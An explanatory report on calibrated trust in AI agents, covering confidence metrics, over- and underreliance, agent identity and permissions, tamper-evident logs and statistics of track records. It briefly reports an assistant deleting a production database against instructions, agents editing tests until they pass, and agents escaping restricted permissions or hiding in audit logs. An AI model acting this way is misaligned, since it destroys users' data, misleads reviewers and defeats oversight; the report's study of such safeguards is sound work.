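# Trust architecture for AI agents: reliability records, honest uncertainty and early warning of failure

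## What calibrated trust in an AI agent means

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a browser, a code editor or a database, to work on a task over many steps. It is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it. Because an agent takes actions as well as answering questions, the person responsible for it has to decide how far to rely on what it does. A trust architecture is the set of records, confidence reports and warnings that inform that decision. Its aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on the agent as much as its performance warrants.

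A developer asks a coding agent to replace an outdated payment library. The agent reads the code, edits a dozen files, runs the tests and reports that the job is done. The developer can accept the work as it stands, check it by reading the changes and running further tests, or take over and finish the job by hand. The same choice comes up during a task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier default setting of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. People who repeatedly clicked "approve" gradually stopped paying close attention. A supervisor whose customer-service agent issues refunds faces much the same decision.

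Checking all of an agent's work uses up most of the time it saves, but leaving the work unchecked can be worse. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

### Recording, reporting and warning

A trust architecture has three functions. For each past run, it records whether the work held up, what type of task it was and which version of the agent did it, preferably with a trace (a step-by-step log of inputs, tool calls, results and errors). It reports uncertainty about the current run, for instance as a percentage or a hedging phrase. It also warns of failure when a run resembles a known failure mode, such as editing a test until it passes instead of fixing the code.

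Each function has a gap that the others may fill. A record of fifty earlier library replacements gives the developer a base rate but cannot identify which replacement will fail today. A confidence report can vary from task to task, but it usually comes from the system whose work is in doubt. Warnings depend on somebody having described the failure beforehand, so a new kind of mistake triggers no warning.

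*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) sketches a design that combines reliability records, honest uncertainty and early warning of failure. Its example agent diagnoses faults in a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the agent proposes a cause and tests it in a simulation. If the predicted risk exceeds a set limit, a supervising component authorises a reversible reduction in power. If a check fails or the evidence conflicts, that component halts the agent, gives a short explanation and hands the case to a person. Every step goes into an audit trail that nobody can alter afterwards. The example includes no test results, so it doesn't show whether operators would trust such an agent more accurately.

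### Trust, reliance and reliability

In everyday speech, "trusting" an agent can mean thinking well of it or leaving it to do the work. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on autopilots, process controllers and similar machinery, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because reliance also depends on workload, time pressure, the effort of engaging the automation and operators' confidence in their own skill. A developer with a deadline may merge code from an agent she distrusts, while another may think well of the agent but write a five-line fix himself because describing it would take longer.

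People can rely heavily on an AI system even when they don't trust it much. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated AI systems as less competent than human experts, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on them heavily. The AI was available and anonymous, and asking it carried no social risk. Changing how much those students trusted the AI might have changed their behaviour very little.

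Reliability is a property of the agent, not the user. Nowaczyk defines it as the consistent achievement of intended outcomes under stated conditions, with evidence that failure modes are known, contained and recoverable. An average success rate leaves out most of this. One coding agent may complete every small bug fix and fail every database migration, while another fails at random, and both may average 70%. A developer can work around the first agent's failures by not assigning it migrations, but can't predict which tasks the second will fail. Rabanser and colleagues therefore split reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and the severity of failures, which they measure with twelve metrics.

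Reliance on a system is appropriate when a person's trust matches the system's reliability and the person acts on that trust. Lee and See explain that overtrust leads to misuse and distrust leads to disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and listed ways to do so, such as showing operators the automation's past performance and how it depends on the situation.

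Calibrated trust matches an agent's overall capability, but it also needs what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is the degree to which trust rises and falls with capability, and specificity is the degree to which it attaches to a particular function or moment. A developer with good specificity trusts the agent with bug fixes but watches it during migrations, and revises both judgements when a new version arrives. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) cites a further condition from automation research, that trust is appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts an agent out of general optimism may happen to trust it the right amount, but will trust a worse agent just as much.

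### Scoring an agent's confidence

Agent calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Discrimination is how well that confidence separates the tasks the agent succeeds at from those it fails. An agent can score very differently on the two measures, as two imaginary coding agents illustrate. Both attempt the same ten tasks and succeed on the same seven.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
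|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence on the seven successes | 70% | 90% |
| Stated confidence on the three failures | 70% | 60% |
| Expected calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC (1 is best, 0.5 is chance) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.21 | 0.115 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts tasks into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the tasks:

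ECE = Σ (tasks in bin ÷ all tasks) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

All of Agent A's tasks fall into one bin, where it states 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time, so its error is zero. Agent B has two bins: it succeeds on every task where it states 90%, a gap of 0.1, and fails every task where it states 60%, a gap of 0.6. Weighted by the share of tasks in each bin, its error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. The measure ignores the direction of each gap, so B's underconfidence in the first bin does not cancel its overconfidence in the second.

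AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs. Agent B had higher confidence in the success in all 21, so its AUROC is 1. Every pair is a tie for Agent A, which gives it an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

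The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Agent A scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21. Agent B scores (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.115. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule, because an agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to success. It responds to calibration and discrimination together. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract both ECE and the Brier score from 1, so that higher numbers are better in their results.)

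Agent A is better calibrated than Agent B, but its estimates are nearly useless for deciding what to check. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always finds any fault, while a missed fault loses the developer an hour. With Agent A, leaving a task unchecked loses an expected 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes, which is longer than a check, so she should check all ten tasks, which takes 100 minutes. With Agent B, she checks only the three tasks marked 60%, which takes 30 minutes, and misses no faults. If she had only 30 minutes for Agent A and checked three tasks at random, she would catch 0.9 of the three faults on average.

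B's miscalibration can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a missed fault wastes only 20 minutes. A developer who took B's "60%" at face value would expect to lose 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes by accepting the work, which is less time than a check takes. She would accept all three failures and lose an hour. She can avoid this if she learns from a record of past outcomes that B's 60% has so far meant failure. Once she reads 90% as "succeeds" and 60% as "fails", B's errors on these ten tasks disappear, though ten tasks are far too few to establish such a rule for a real agent. Reinterpreting A's estimates wouldn't help her tell successes from failures, because A gives every task the same number. Calibration matters most for decisions about the whole batch. A manager would correctly expect three failures in ten from A's 70%, but only about two from B's average of 81%.

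Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same point about models that answer factual questions, and estimate how many correct answers are lost when discrimination is weak. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of its answers and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers, they had to discard 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. The published AUROCs they reviewed mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions, so Agent B's perfect separation is an idealisation. With a coding agent, the developer would check the doubtful work instead of discarding it, so poor discrimination would mean spending hours reviewing code that was fine.

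### The agent's calibration and the user's

ECE, AUROC and the Brier score describe the agent's confidence. User calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the agent's actual reliability. Improving the agent's calibration need not improve the user's, because the user may never see the confidence figure or may ignore it. A user can also be well calibrated about a badly calibrated agent, for example by learning from experience that its "95%" means about 70%.

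In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. They measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to its answers. Participants saw only the question and the model's written explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the explanations conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

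The researchers then had the models write explanations in low-, medium- and high-confidence wording. When they kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and those answers became no more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. The experiment shows that people can get better at judging when to trust a model without getting better results. However, it used chatbot answers from models that are now several generations old, and a developer who can read the code has options these participants lacked.

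### Overreliance and underreliance

Reliance can go wrong in two directions, depending on whether the agent's work was any good.

| | The agent's work is right | The agent's work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| The user rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Checking an agent's work postpones the choice of whether to rely on it. A developer who reads the agent's changes, finds them sound and merges them has relied on the agent appropriately, although the review took time.

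The table shows why a drop in overreliance is weak evidence that a warning works. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right, and a user accepts 90% of its results whether they are right or wrong. She accepts 27 faulty results and rejects 7 good ones, making 34 mistakes. The interface then adds the same warning to every result, and her acceptance rate falls to 60% for both good and faulty work. Overreliance drops from 27 cases to 18, but underreliance rises from 7 to 28, so her total mistakes rise to 46. If the warning instead appeared mainly on faulty work, and cut acceptance there to 30% without affecting the rest, she would accept 9 faulty results and reject 7 good ones. The blanket warning might still be worth having where accepting faulty work does much more harm than rejecting good work. In this example, it reduces total harm if a wrong acceptance is more than 2.3 times as harmful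 as a wrong rejection.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes an experiment with 400 online participants. People answered difficult questions from the American law school admission test, saw a chatbot's advice and answered again. The researchers counted only cases where the advice contradicted the first answer. Highlighting the words the model was least sure of cut the share of wrong advice that people followed from 56% to 38%. The share of right advice they followed also fell, from 66% to 52%, although that drop could have been chance. A plain reminder to verify the advice worked better and improved the ratio of good to bad acceptances, but the benefit did not carry over to a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar.

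Matching the acceptance rate to the agent's success rate doesn't solve the problem either. If the user of the 70% agent accepted 70% of its work at random, her reliance would look calibrated on average. But out of 100 results, she would accept 21 faulty ones and reject 21 good ones, for a total of 42 mistakes, compared with 30 if she accepted everything. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that neither trust ratings nor agreement rates show whether reliance is appropriate. Researchers have to know which advice was right and count acceptances separately for right and wrong advice.

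### What each kind of evidence can show

That requirement limits what different studies can settle. Theory can establish what must be true, such as that a constant confidence figure cannot help anyone decide what to check, but not how large any effect is. Benchmarks that run an agent repeatedly on the same tasks measure how much its results vary under test conditions, and tests of self-assessment measure whether its confidence carries information worth passing on, but neither involves a user. Execution records and incident reports describe failures in real work, often in detail. However, incident reports rarely include how many similar runs went well, so they can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

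Experiments with people most directly test how well users calibrate their trust, because the researchers know the right answers and can assign warnings at random. But most of these experiments differ from a developer's situation. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and the typical task was to accept or reject a piece of advice rather than supervise a system that takes actions.

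Observing users shows how they rely on an agent in real use, but usually not whether their decisions were correct. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts and argues that manual review can become a habit. The figure comes from the company's own data, and the company uses it to support a feature that removes most of those prompts. It also measures only how often users approved commands, not whether they should have. The rate could be 97% because that share of commands was harmless and users stopped the rest, which would be close to perfect reliance, or because users approved dangerous commands along with harmless ones.

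## How far the comparison with authentication holds

Web users send passwords and card numbers to servers they have never inspected, because their browsers first check a certificate that identifies the site. Several proposals would create similar safeguards for AI agents, with signed identities, limited permissions and logs that nobody can secretly alter. The rationale is that these tools already let people deal safely with computers they can't inspect, so they should also help people rely on agents. Much of this technology also works for agents, but it establishes who is acting and what they may do, while a developer deciding whether to merge an agent's code mostly needs to know whether the code works.

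### Credentials and permissions

Authentication checks who or what is acting, and authorisation decides what it may do. Both usually depend on digitally signed credentials. The issuer signs them with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes a single character of the signed data, the check fails. The table follows two credentials from issue to withdrawal: a website's certificate, and an access token for the coding agent that is replacing the payment library.

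| Stage | Website's certificate | Coding agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A certificate authority confirms that the applicant controls the domain, then signs | The company's server signs a token once the developer approves the job |
| Presentation | The site sends the certificate when a browser connects | The agent attaches the token to each request |
| Verification | The browser checks the signature and makes the site prove it holds the private key | The code repository checks the signature |
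| Scope | Covers only the named domains | Allows edits to one repository |
| Expiry | After weeks or months | After an hour |
| Revocation | The authority withdraws it if someone steals the key | The developer cancels it if the agent misbehaves |

OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for access tokens, lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. OpenID Connect adds to it information about who the user is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending both so that users can delegate authority to agents and set a policy for all their agents in one place. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard ways to represent an agent's identity, the chain of delegation behind it, and attestation, which is evidence that the software running is the software claimed.

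Many people skip all this. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes users sharing their own login details with agents, or giving them long-lived keys that work for anyone who has them. An agent with its user's credentials can do whatever the user can, and its actions look like the user's. The post recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system operating it, and short-lived credentials that cover only what it needs.

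Delegation becomes harder when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose the coding agent asks a testing agent for help, and the testing agent asks a third agent to set up a database. The database server then has to check that the developer authorised the third agent's request. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, finds that no production-ready standard lets every server along such a chain trace the authority back to a person. It also finds that, under unmodified OAuth, the agent must either reuse the user's own token, which amounts to impersonation, or hold a permanent key with far too much access.

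Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outlined a NIST project to apply existing standards to agents. Much of their paper is a list of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last longer than one task. They also ask how to apply least privilege, the rule of granting no more access than a job needs, when nobody can fully predict what the job will involve. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments ("SI", for super intelligence, is the page's term for AI). The project will start with agents inside organisations and leave aside agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the hardest to identify.

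The comparison works best for limited permissions, because they reduce the harm an agent can do even if nobody has estimated its reliability. If the Replit assistant's credentials had not allowed deletion, the production database would have rejected the command even though the assistant was ignoring its instructions. In Rabanser and colleagues' terms, permissions reduce the severity of failures but do not change consistency or predictability. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding forgotten credentials.

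### Extra proof for riskier actions

Step-up authentication requires stronger proof of identity for riskier requests. A bank may show the balance to anyone with the password, but ask for a code from the customer's phone before a large transfer. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google researchers, applies a similar rule to agents. It would confine each agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the tools critical to its objective, and require a person's explicit approval for any further privileges. In comments to NIST, the identity company SpruceID says that approval requests should make sense out of context, so that an approver who hasn't followed the run can judge them.

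A trust architecture can also escalate when the agent's confidence is low. If *p* is the probability that an action is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong and *c* the cost of a check that always finds the fault, then a check is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

In the earlier example, a check takes the developer ten minutes. If a mistake takes an hour to fix, she should check any action with less than an 83% chance of being right. If a mistake destroys a database that takes 40 hours to rebuild, the threshold rises to 99.6%, so she should check an action that is 99% likely to be right but not one that is 99.9% likely. To decide this from the agent's stated confidence, she would need it to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. It is simpler to require approval for every action that could destroy the database, and to use confidence only where mistakes are quick to fix.

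Low confidence is also a weaker signal than a missing phone code. The code works because it is independent of the password, so a thief who has stolen one usually doesn't have the other. An agent's confidence usually isn't independent of the judgment it rates, so a model that has misread the instructions may be sure of its reading. Human approval is an independent check only if the person reviews the request. NIST compares constant permission requests from agents to a known attack on login systems, in which the attacker sends prompt after prompt until the victim accepts one.

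Zero trust extends the checking to every request. Company networks traditionally treated a device as safe once it was inside. Under zero trust, which NIST set out in Special Publication 800-207 in 2020, being inside the network is not a reason to trust a device. A policy engine evaluates each access request, an enforcement point allows or blocks it, and access to one resource doesn't give access to another. For the coding agent, this would mean checking its authority each time it tries to reach a new system, instead of trusting the whole run because it began properly. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply these principles to agents, and whether permissions can change during a task as an agent gains new tools.

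In one variant in the NIST publication, the policy engine combines several kinds of evidence, such as the state of the device, into a confidence score and compares it with a threshold for the resource. This score is close to a reliability estimate, but it concerns whether the request is legitimate. A coding agent could receive the highest score just before running a badly written database migration.

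### Logs that expose tampering

An agent's track record is worth little if its operator can delete the failures. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the latest entry and the hash before it:

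hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

A toy version shows the effect. It starts from zero and, for each run, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, and keeps the last two digits. The final column shows the hashes after the operator changes the failure in run 2 to a success.

| Run | Original outcome | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
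| 1 | Success | 01 | 01 |
| 2 | Failure | 07 | 08 |
| 3 | Success | 50 | 57 |
| 4 | Success | 51 | 00 |

A customer who wrote down "51" after the fourth run can recompute the chain later and see that something has changed, without having her own copy of the log. But somebody outside the operator's control has to keep the "51". Otherwise the operator can alter run 2, recompute everything after it and present "00" as the original hash.

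Certificate Transparency solves this problem for websites by making the logs public. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued themselves certificates for Google's domains. Browsers accepted the certificates because the signatures were valid. Engineers at Google then developed a system of public, append-only logs of certificates. Each log arranges its hashes in a tree, combining them in pairs until a single hash remains. Proving that one certificate is among a million takes only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Another proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged. Major browsers reject public certificates without evidence of logging, and domain owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. An authority can still issue a wrong certificate, but it is hard to hide.

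Marchal and colleagues want something similar for communication between agents. When one agent queries another, an unalterable log would record the query, its purpose and the first agent's credentials, along with the second agent's signed reply and a summary of how it reached its answer. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine both logs.

Two features of Certificate Transparency are hard to reproduce in reliability records for agents. First, a certificate authority gains nothing by leaving a certificate out of the logs, because browsers would reject it, but an agent's operator can run a task privately and log it only if it goes well. To prevent this, a code repository could refuse changes from any run that wasn't logged before it started. Second, a domain owner can recognise a false certificate immediately because she knows which ones she asked for, but nobody can recognise a false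 "success" in an agent's log without checking the work.

Security can fail in the same way. Enterprise Security Tech reports that government guidance on agents describes compromised agents with excessive permissions that approve payments or change contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs. Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, argues for a broader idea of integrity that covers accidental errors as well as attacks. His definition includes authentication and secure auditing, but also requires data to be correct from the moment of collection. A hash chain does not protect against an entry that was wrong from the start.

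### Why a verified agent can still be wrong

A signature check takes a fraction of a second and gives a yes-or-no answer. Reliability is a probability that depends on the task and takes many runs to estimate. The coding agent's signature is as valid on its incorrect migrations as on its correct bug fixes.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between whether an ID is verifiable and whether it is accurate. The paper proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The ID would combine a unique identifier with information such as safety certificates, past incidents or the system card (the developer's published description of the system and its test results). An ID is verifiable, in the paper's sense, if nobody altered it on the way, the claimed author issued it and it belongs to the instance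 presenting it. A verifiable ID can still be inaccurate, because its author can make mistakes. The paper notes that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. An ID linked to that card could pass every cryptographic check and still describe an older model.

The same paper compares AI IDs to the tail numbers on aircraft, which can be used to look up each aircraft's maintenance and incident history. The comparison is weaker for agents that last only one session. The instance replacing the payment library today has no history of its own, so the developer has to judge it by earlier runs of the same version. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls a version tag, or a hash of the model's weights, a partial identifier because many agents can share it. Two coding agents built on the same model may have different instructions and tools, and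 so fail at different rates.

Updates create a further problem. Chan and colleagues suggest that a system should get a new identifier when its underlying model changes, and that a fine-tuned version (one with additional training) should have its own identifier with a link to the original. Suppose the coding agent had completed 48 of 50 library replacements before its provider changed the model. The developer could see from the new identifier that the 96% success rate came from a different version, but not whether the new version succeeds 99% of the time or 80%. A website's certificate includes its expiry date, but a success rate can go out of date whenever somebody changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

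*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that certificates for an agent's behaviour could state which tools it can use, how it handles sensitive information and how much autonomy it has. Some claims are much easier to check than others. An auditor can look up which tools an agent has access to, but not whether it will ever break a safety rule. The paper advises certifying only what current science can establish, since anything more could create a false sense of security. Claims about future behaviour may also become outdated the longer an agent operates, and the paper leaves open when an authority should revoke a certificate.

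Certifiers can be unreliable too. Chan and colleagues describe how TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often carried out none of the checks it claimed to make. One analysis found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A badge that is easy to get is most valuable to sites that people would otherwise distrust. An "approved agent" badge could attract untrustworthy applicants for the same reason, unless somebody audits the certifier.

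Marchal and colleagues treat credentials as only part of what makes an agent trustworthy. The agent must also demonstrate competence, be honest about the limits of its knowledge and be what they call falsifiable. They want competence thresholds agreed for each field before widespread deployment. A falsifiable agent gives its evidence and states the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, so that others can prove it wrong. Their framework mainly concerns agents that find, assess and produce knowledge, and they do not test whether it helps anyone decide when to rely on one. Software is an easier case because, as Chan and colleagues note, a customer who does not know how reliable a coding agent is can still test the code it delivers.

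### How users read the padlock

For years, browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of any site with a secure connection. The padlock meant that the connection was encrypted and that the site controlled the domain in the address bar, not that the site's owner was honest. *It builds trust with the customers*, by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark at Google, surveyed 1,880 people online and found that 89% had misconceptions about the icon. Researchers writing for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ also found people who thought it marked a "trustworthy" or "genuine" website.

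In Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), Google announced that Chrome would drop the padlock. It cited its own 2021 research, in which only 11% of participants understood the icon's precise meaning. (This figure and the survey's 89% add up to 100%, so they are probably one result.) Google added that the misunderstanding was harmful because nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, also use secure connections. In September 2023, it replaced the padlock with a neutral symbol that looks like a pair of sliders.

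A "verified agent" badge could mislead people in the same way, since it would be just as valid on an agent that fails half its tasks. But the survey doesn't show that the padlock made most people trust bad sites. When the researchers asked participants to judge a site's trustworthiness, only 23% to 44% mentioned the padlock, so many people may have misunderstood the icon without acting on it. The evidence also comes from websites, and someone who works with an agent every day sees far more of its mistakes than a shopper sees of an online store's.

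Browsers check certificates automatically and warn users or block the page when a check fails, so web security doesn't depend on people understanding the icon. Chan and colleagues suggest that software could check agents' IDs in the same way, but say it is unclear what information would justify refusing to deal with an AI system. A 90% success rate is harder to judge than an invalid signature, because it may be good enough for drafting test cases and far too low for issuing refunds.

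### Why a track record needs an identity

Defenders of agent IDs can accept all of these limits and still argue that a record needs an identity to attach to. An investigator can look up an aircraft's past faults only because its tail number links those faults to it.

Suppose the coding agent works through the developer's account. In a month, the agent makes 60 changes to the code, 18 of them faulty, and the developer makes 40, 2 of them faulty. The log records all 100 changes under one account, so it shows only a combined failure rate of 20%, although the agent's rate is 30% and the developer's is 5%. Nobody can recover the two rates later unless something else distinguishes the agent's changes from the developer's. The separate identities that NIST recommends for accountability would also make it possible to measure reliability.

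Identity also makes it harder to escape a bad record. Without it, an operator whose agent keeps failing could relaunch it under a new name with a clean history. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company with a legal identity. Customers could then check the operator's record as well as the agent's. Schneier argues that people won't trust even a perfectly accurate AI system if nobody can guarantee that hackers haven't tampered with it. The developer can't use an agent's record of good work to judge an impostor using its name.

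The reply shows that a track record requires identity, but not that every agent needs a cryptographic ID. Within one company, where nobody has much reason to forge the logs, a plain label on each run may be enough. Signatures matter more when a customer has to rely on a record kept by the seller. IDs can also expose users' activities and help attackers pick targets. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where AI systems make financial transactions or contact people, and would still let systems without IDs use services.

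The label has to identify more than the agent's name to be useful for a track record, because the developer needs to find earlier runs with the same model version, instructions and tools, on the same type of task. Runs that match today's job more closely are more relevant, but there will be fewer of them.

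## What a track record can prove

Suppose the developer finds 300 earlier runs in which the same version of the coding agent, with the same tools, fixed bugs much like today's, and every fix held up. She can conclude that the agent doesn't fail often, and she can use simple statistics to estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. She can't rule out occasional failures, because an agent that fails once in a thousand runs has a 74% chance of producing the same record.

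### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails at a rate *p*, and the runs are independent, so that knowing one outcome doesn't help predict the next. The chance that all *n* runs succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, 300 clean runs in a row would happen 4.9% of the time, and at any higher rate they would happen less often. By convention, statisticians rule out rates that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the 95% upper bound:

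upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The approximation is called the rule of three. For 300 clean runs it gives 1%, so the record supports the claim that the agent fails less than about 1% of the time. Drug safety specialists use the same rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
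|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 25.9% bound means that ten clean runs are too few to tell an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails. It is not the chance that the eleventh run will fail, which Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, put at about 8.3% if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand.

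Each failure increases the number of runs needed to prove that an agent is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails no more than 5% of the time, the developer needs 59 runs if none of them fails, 93 if one does and 124 if two do.

### Records with failures in them

Most records include some failures. A Beta-binomial update turns such a record into a range of plausible success rates. The developer starts with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She adds the number of successes to the first parameter and the number of failures to the second. After 18 successes in 20 runs, she has Beta(19, 3), with a mean of 19 ÷ 22 = 0.86. This is slightly below the raw rate of 0.90 because the prior counts as one extra success and one extra failure.

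For Beta(19, 3), the probability that the true success rate is below *x* is

210*x*¹⁹(1 − *x*)² + 21*x*²⁰(1 − *x*) + *x*²¹

Suppose an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability that its true success rate is below *x* is 2.5% at *x* = 0.70 and 97.5% at *x* = 0.97, so the 95% interval runs from 0.70 to 0.97. The agent may fail almost a third of the time or only one time in thirty. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the interval narrows to between 0.85 and 0.93.

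A trust score that shows only "86%" hides how wide the range of plausible success rates is. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether agents have got worse, allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. In its worked example, an agent needs a success rate of 85%, but after 50 runs the plausible range still extends down to 79%, so the verdict is inconclusive.

### Noticing a decline

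Suppose the agent's long-standing success rate of 95% falls to 85%. In 52 runs, the expected number of failures rises from 2.6 to 7.8. If the developer investigates whenever she sees six or more failures, she will catch the decline 81% of the time, with a 4.5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With fewer runs, she can't have both an 80% chance of detection and a false-alarm rate below 5%.

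This assumes that she knows the old rate exactly. If she has to estimate both rates from logs, she needs about 110 runs of each version, and about 340 of each to detect a fall to 90%. Small changes also take many runs to detect in benchmarks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that each agent must run a whole benchmark about nine times to detect a two-point improvement, and 36 times to detect a one-point improvement.

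Waiting for a batch of 52 runs also wastes time if the agent starts failing badly on the first day. A cumulative-sum chart, a standard tool in factory quality control, updates a running score after every run. To detect a fall from 95% to 85%, it adds 1.10 for each failure and subtracts 0.11 for each success, but never lets the score drop below zero. If the alarm is set at 3, three failures within five runs trigger it, and so do four within sixteen. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to catch a real decline.

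### When the runs are not alike

These calculations are valid only if every run is a draw from the same source, so they no longer hold once somebody updates the agent. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a survey that adapts methods from older branches of engineering, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that the evidence also becomes outdated when the documents an agent searches change. They recommend documenting every change and retesting whatever it affects.

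A success rate can also fall when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose an agent succeeds on 98% of bug fixes and 60% of database migrations. If migrations grow from 5% of its work to 30%, its overall success rate drops from 96% to 87%. Separate records for each type of task would show two steady rates, but each rate would rest on less evidence. If 300 clean runs are split evenly among six types of task, each type has only 50, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to 5.8%.

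Another remedy is to let old evidence fade. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses a Beta score for AI agents that negotiate with one another repeatedly. After every episode, the score keeps 90% of the old evidence and adds the new, so its total never exceeds ten episodes' worth. Even if an agent never failed, its score would level off at 11 ÷ 12, or 92%. Keeping 99% of the old evidence would raise that limit to 99%, but a decline in the agent's reliability would take much longer to show.

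Failures also come in clusters. If the 300 bug fixes come from ten codebases, the 30 fixes in each share tests and quirks. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between fixes in the same codebase, the 300 fixes carry about as much information as 77 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 4%. If every fix in a codebase succeeded or failed together, the developer would have only ten independent results, and the bound would be 25.9%.

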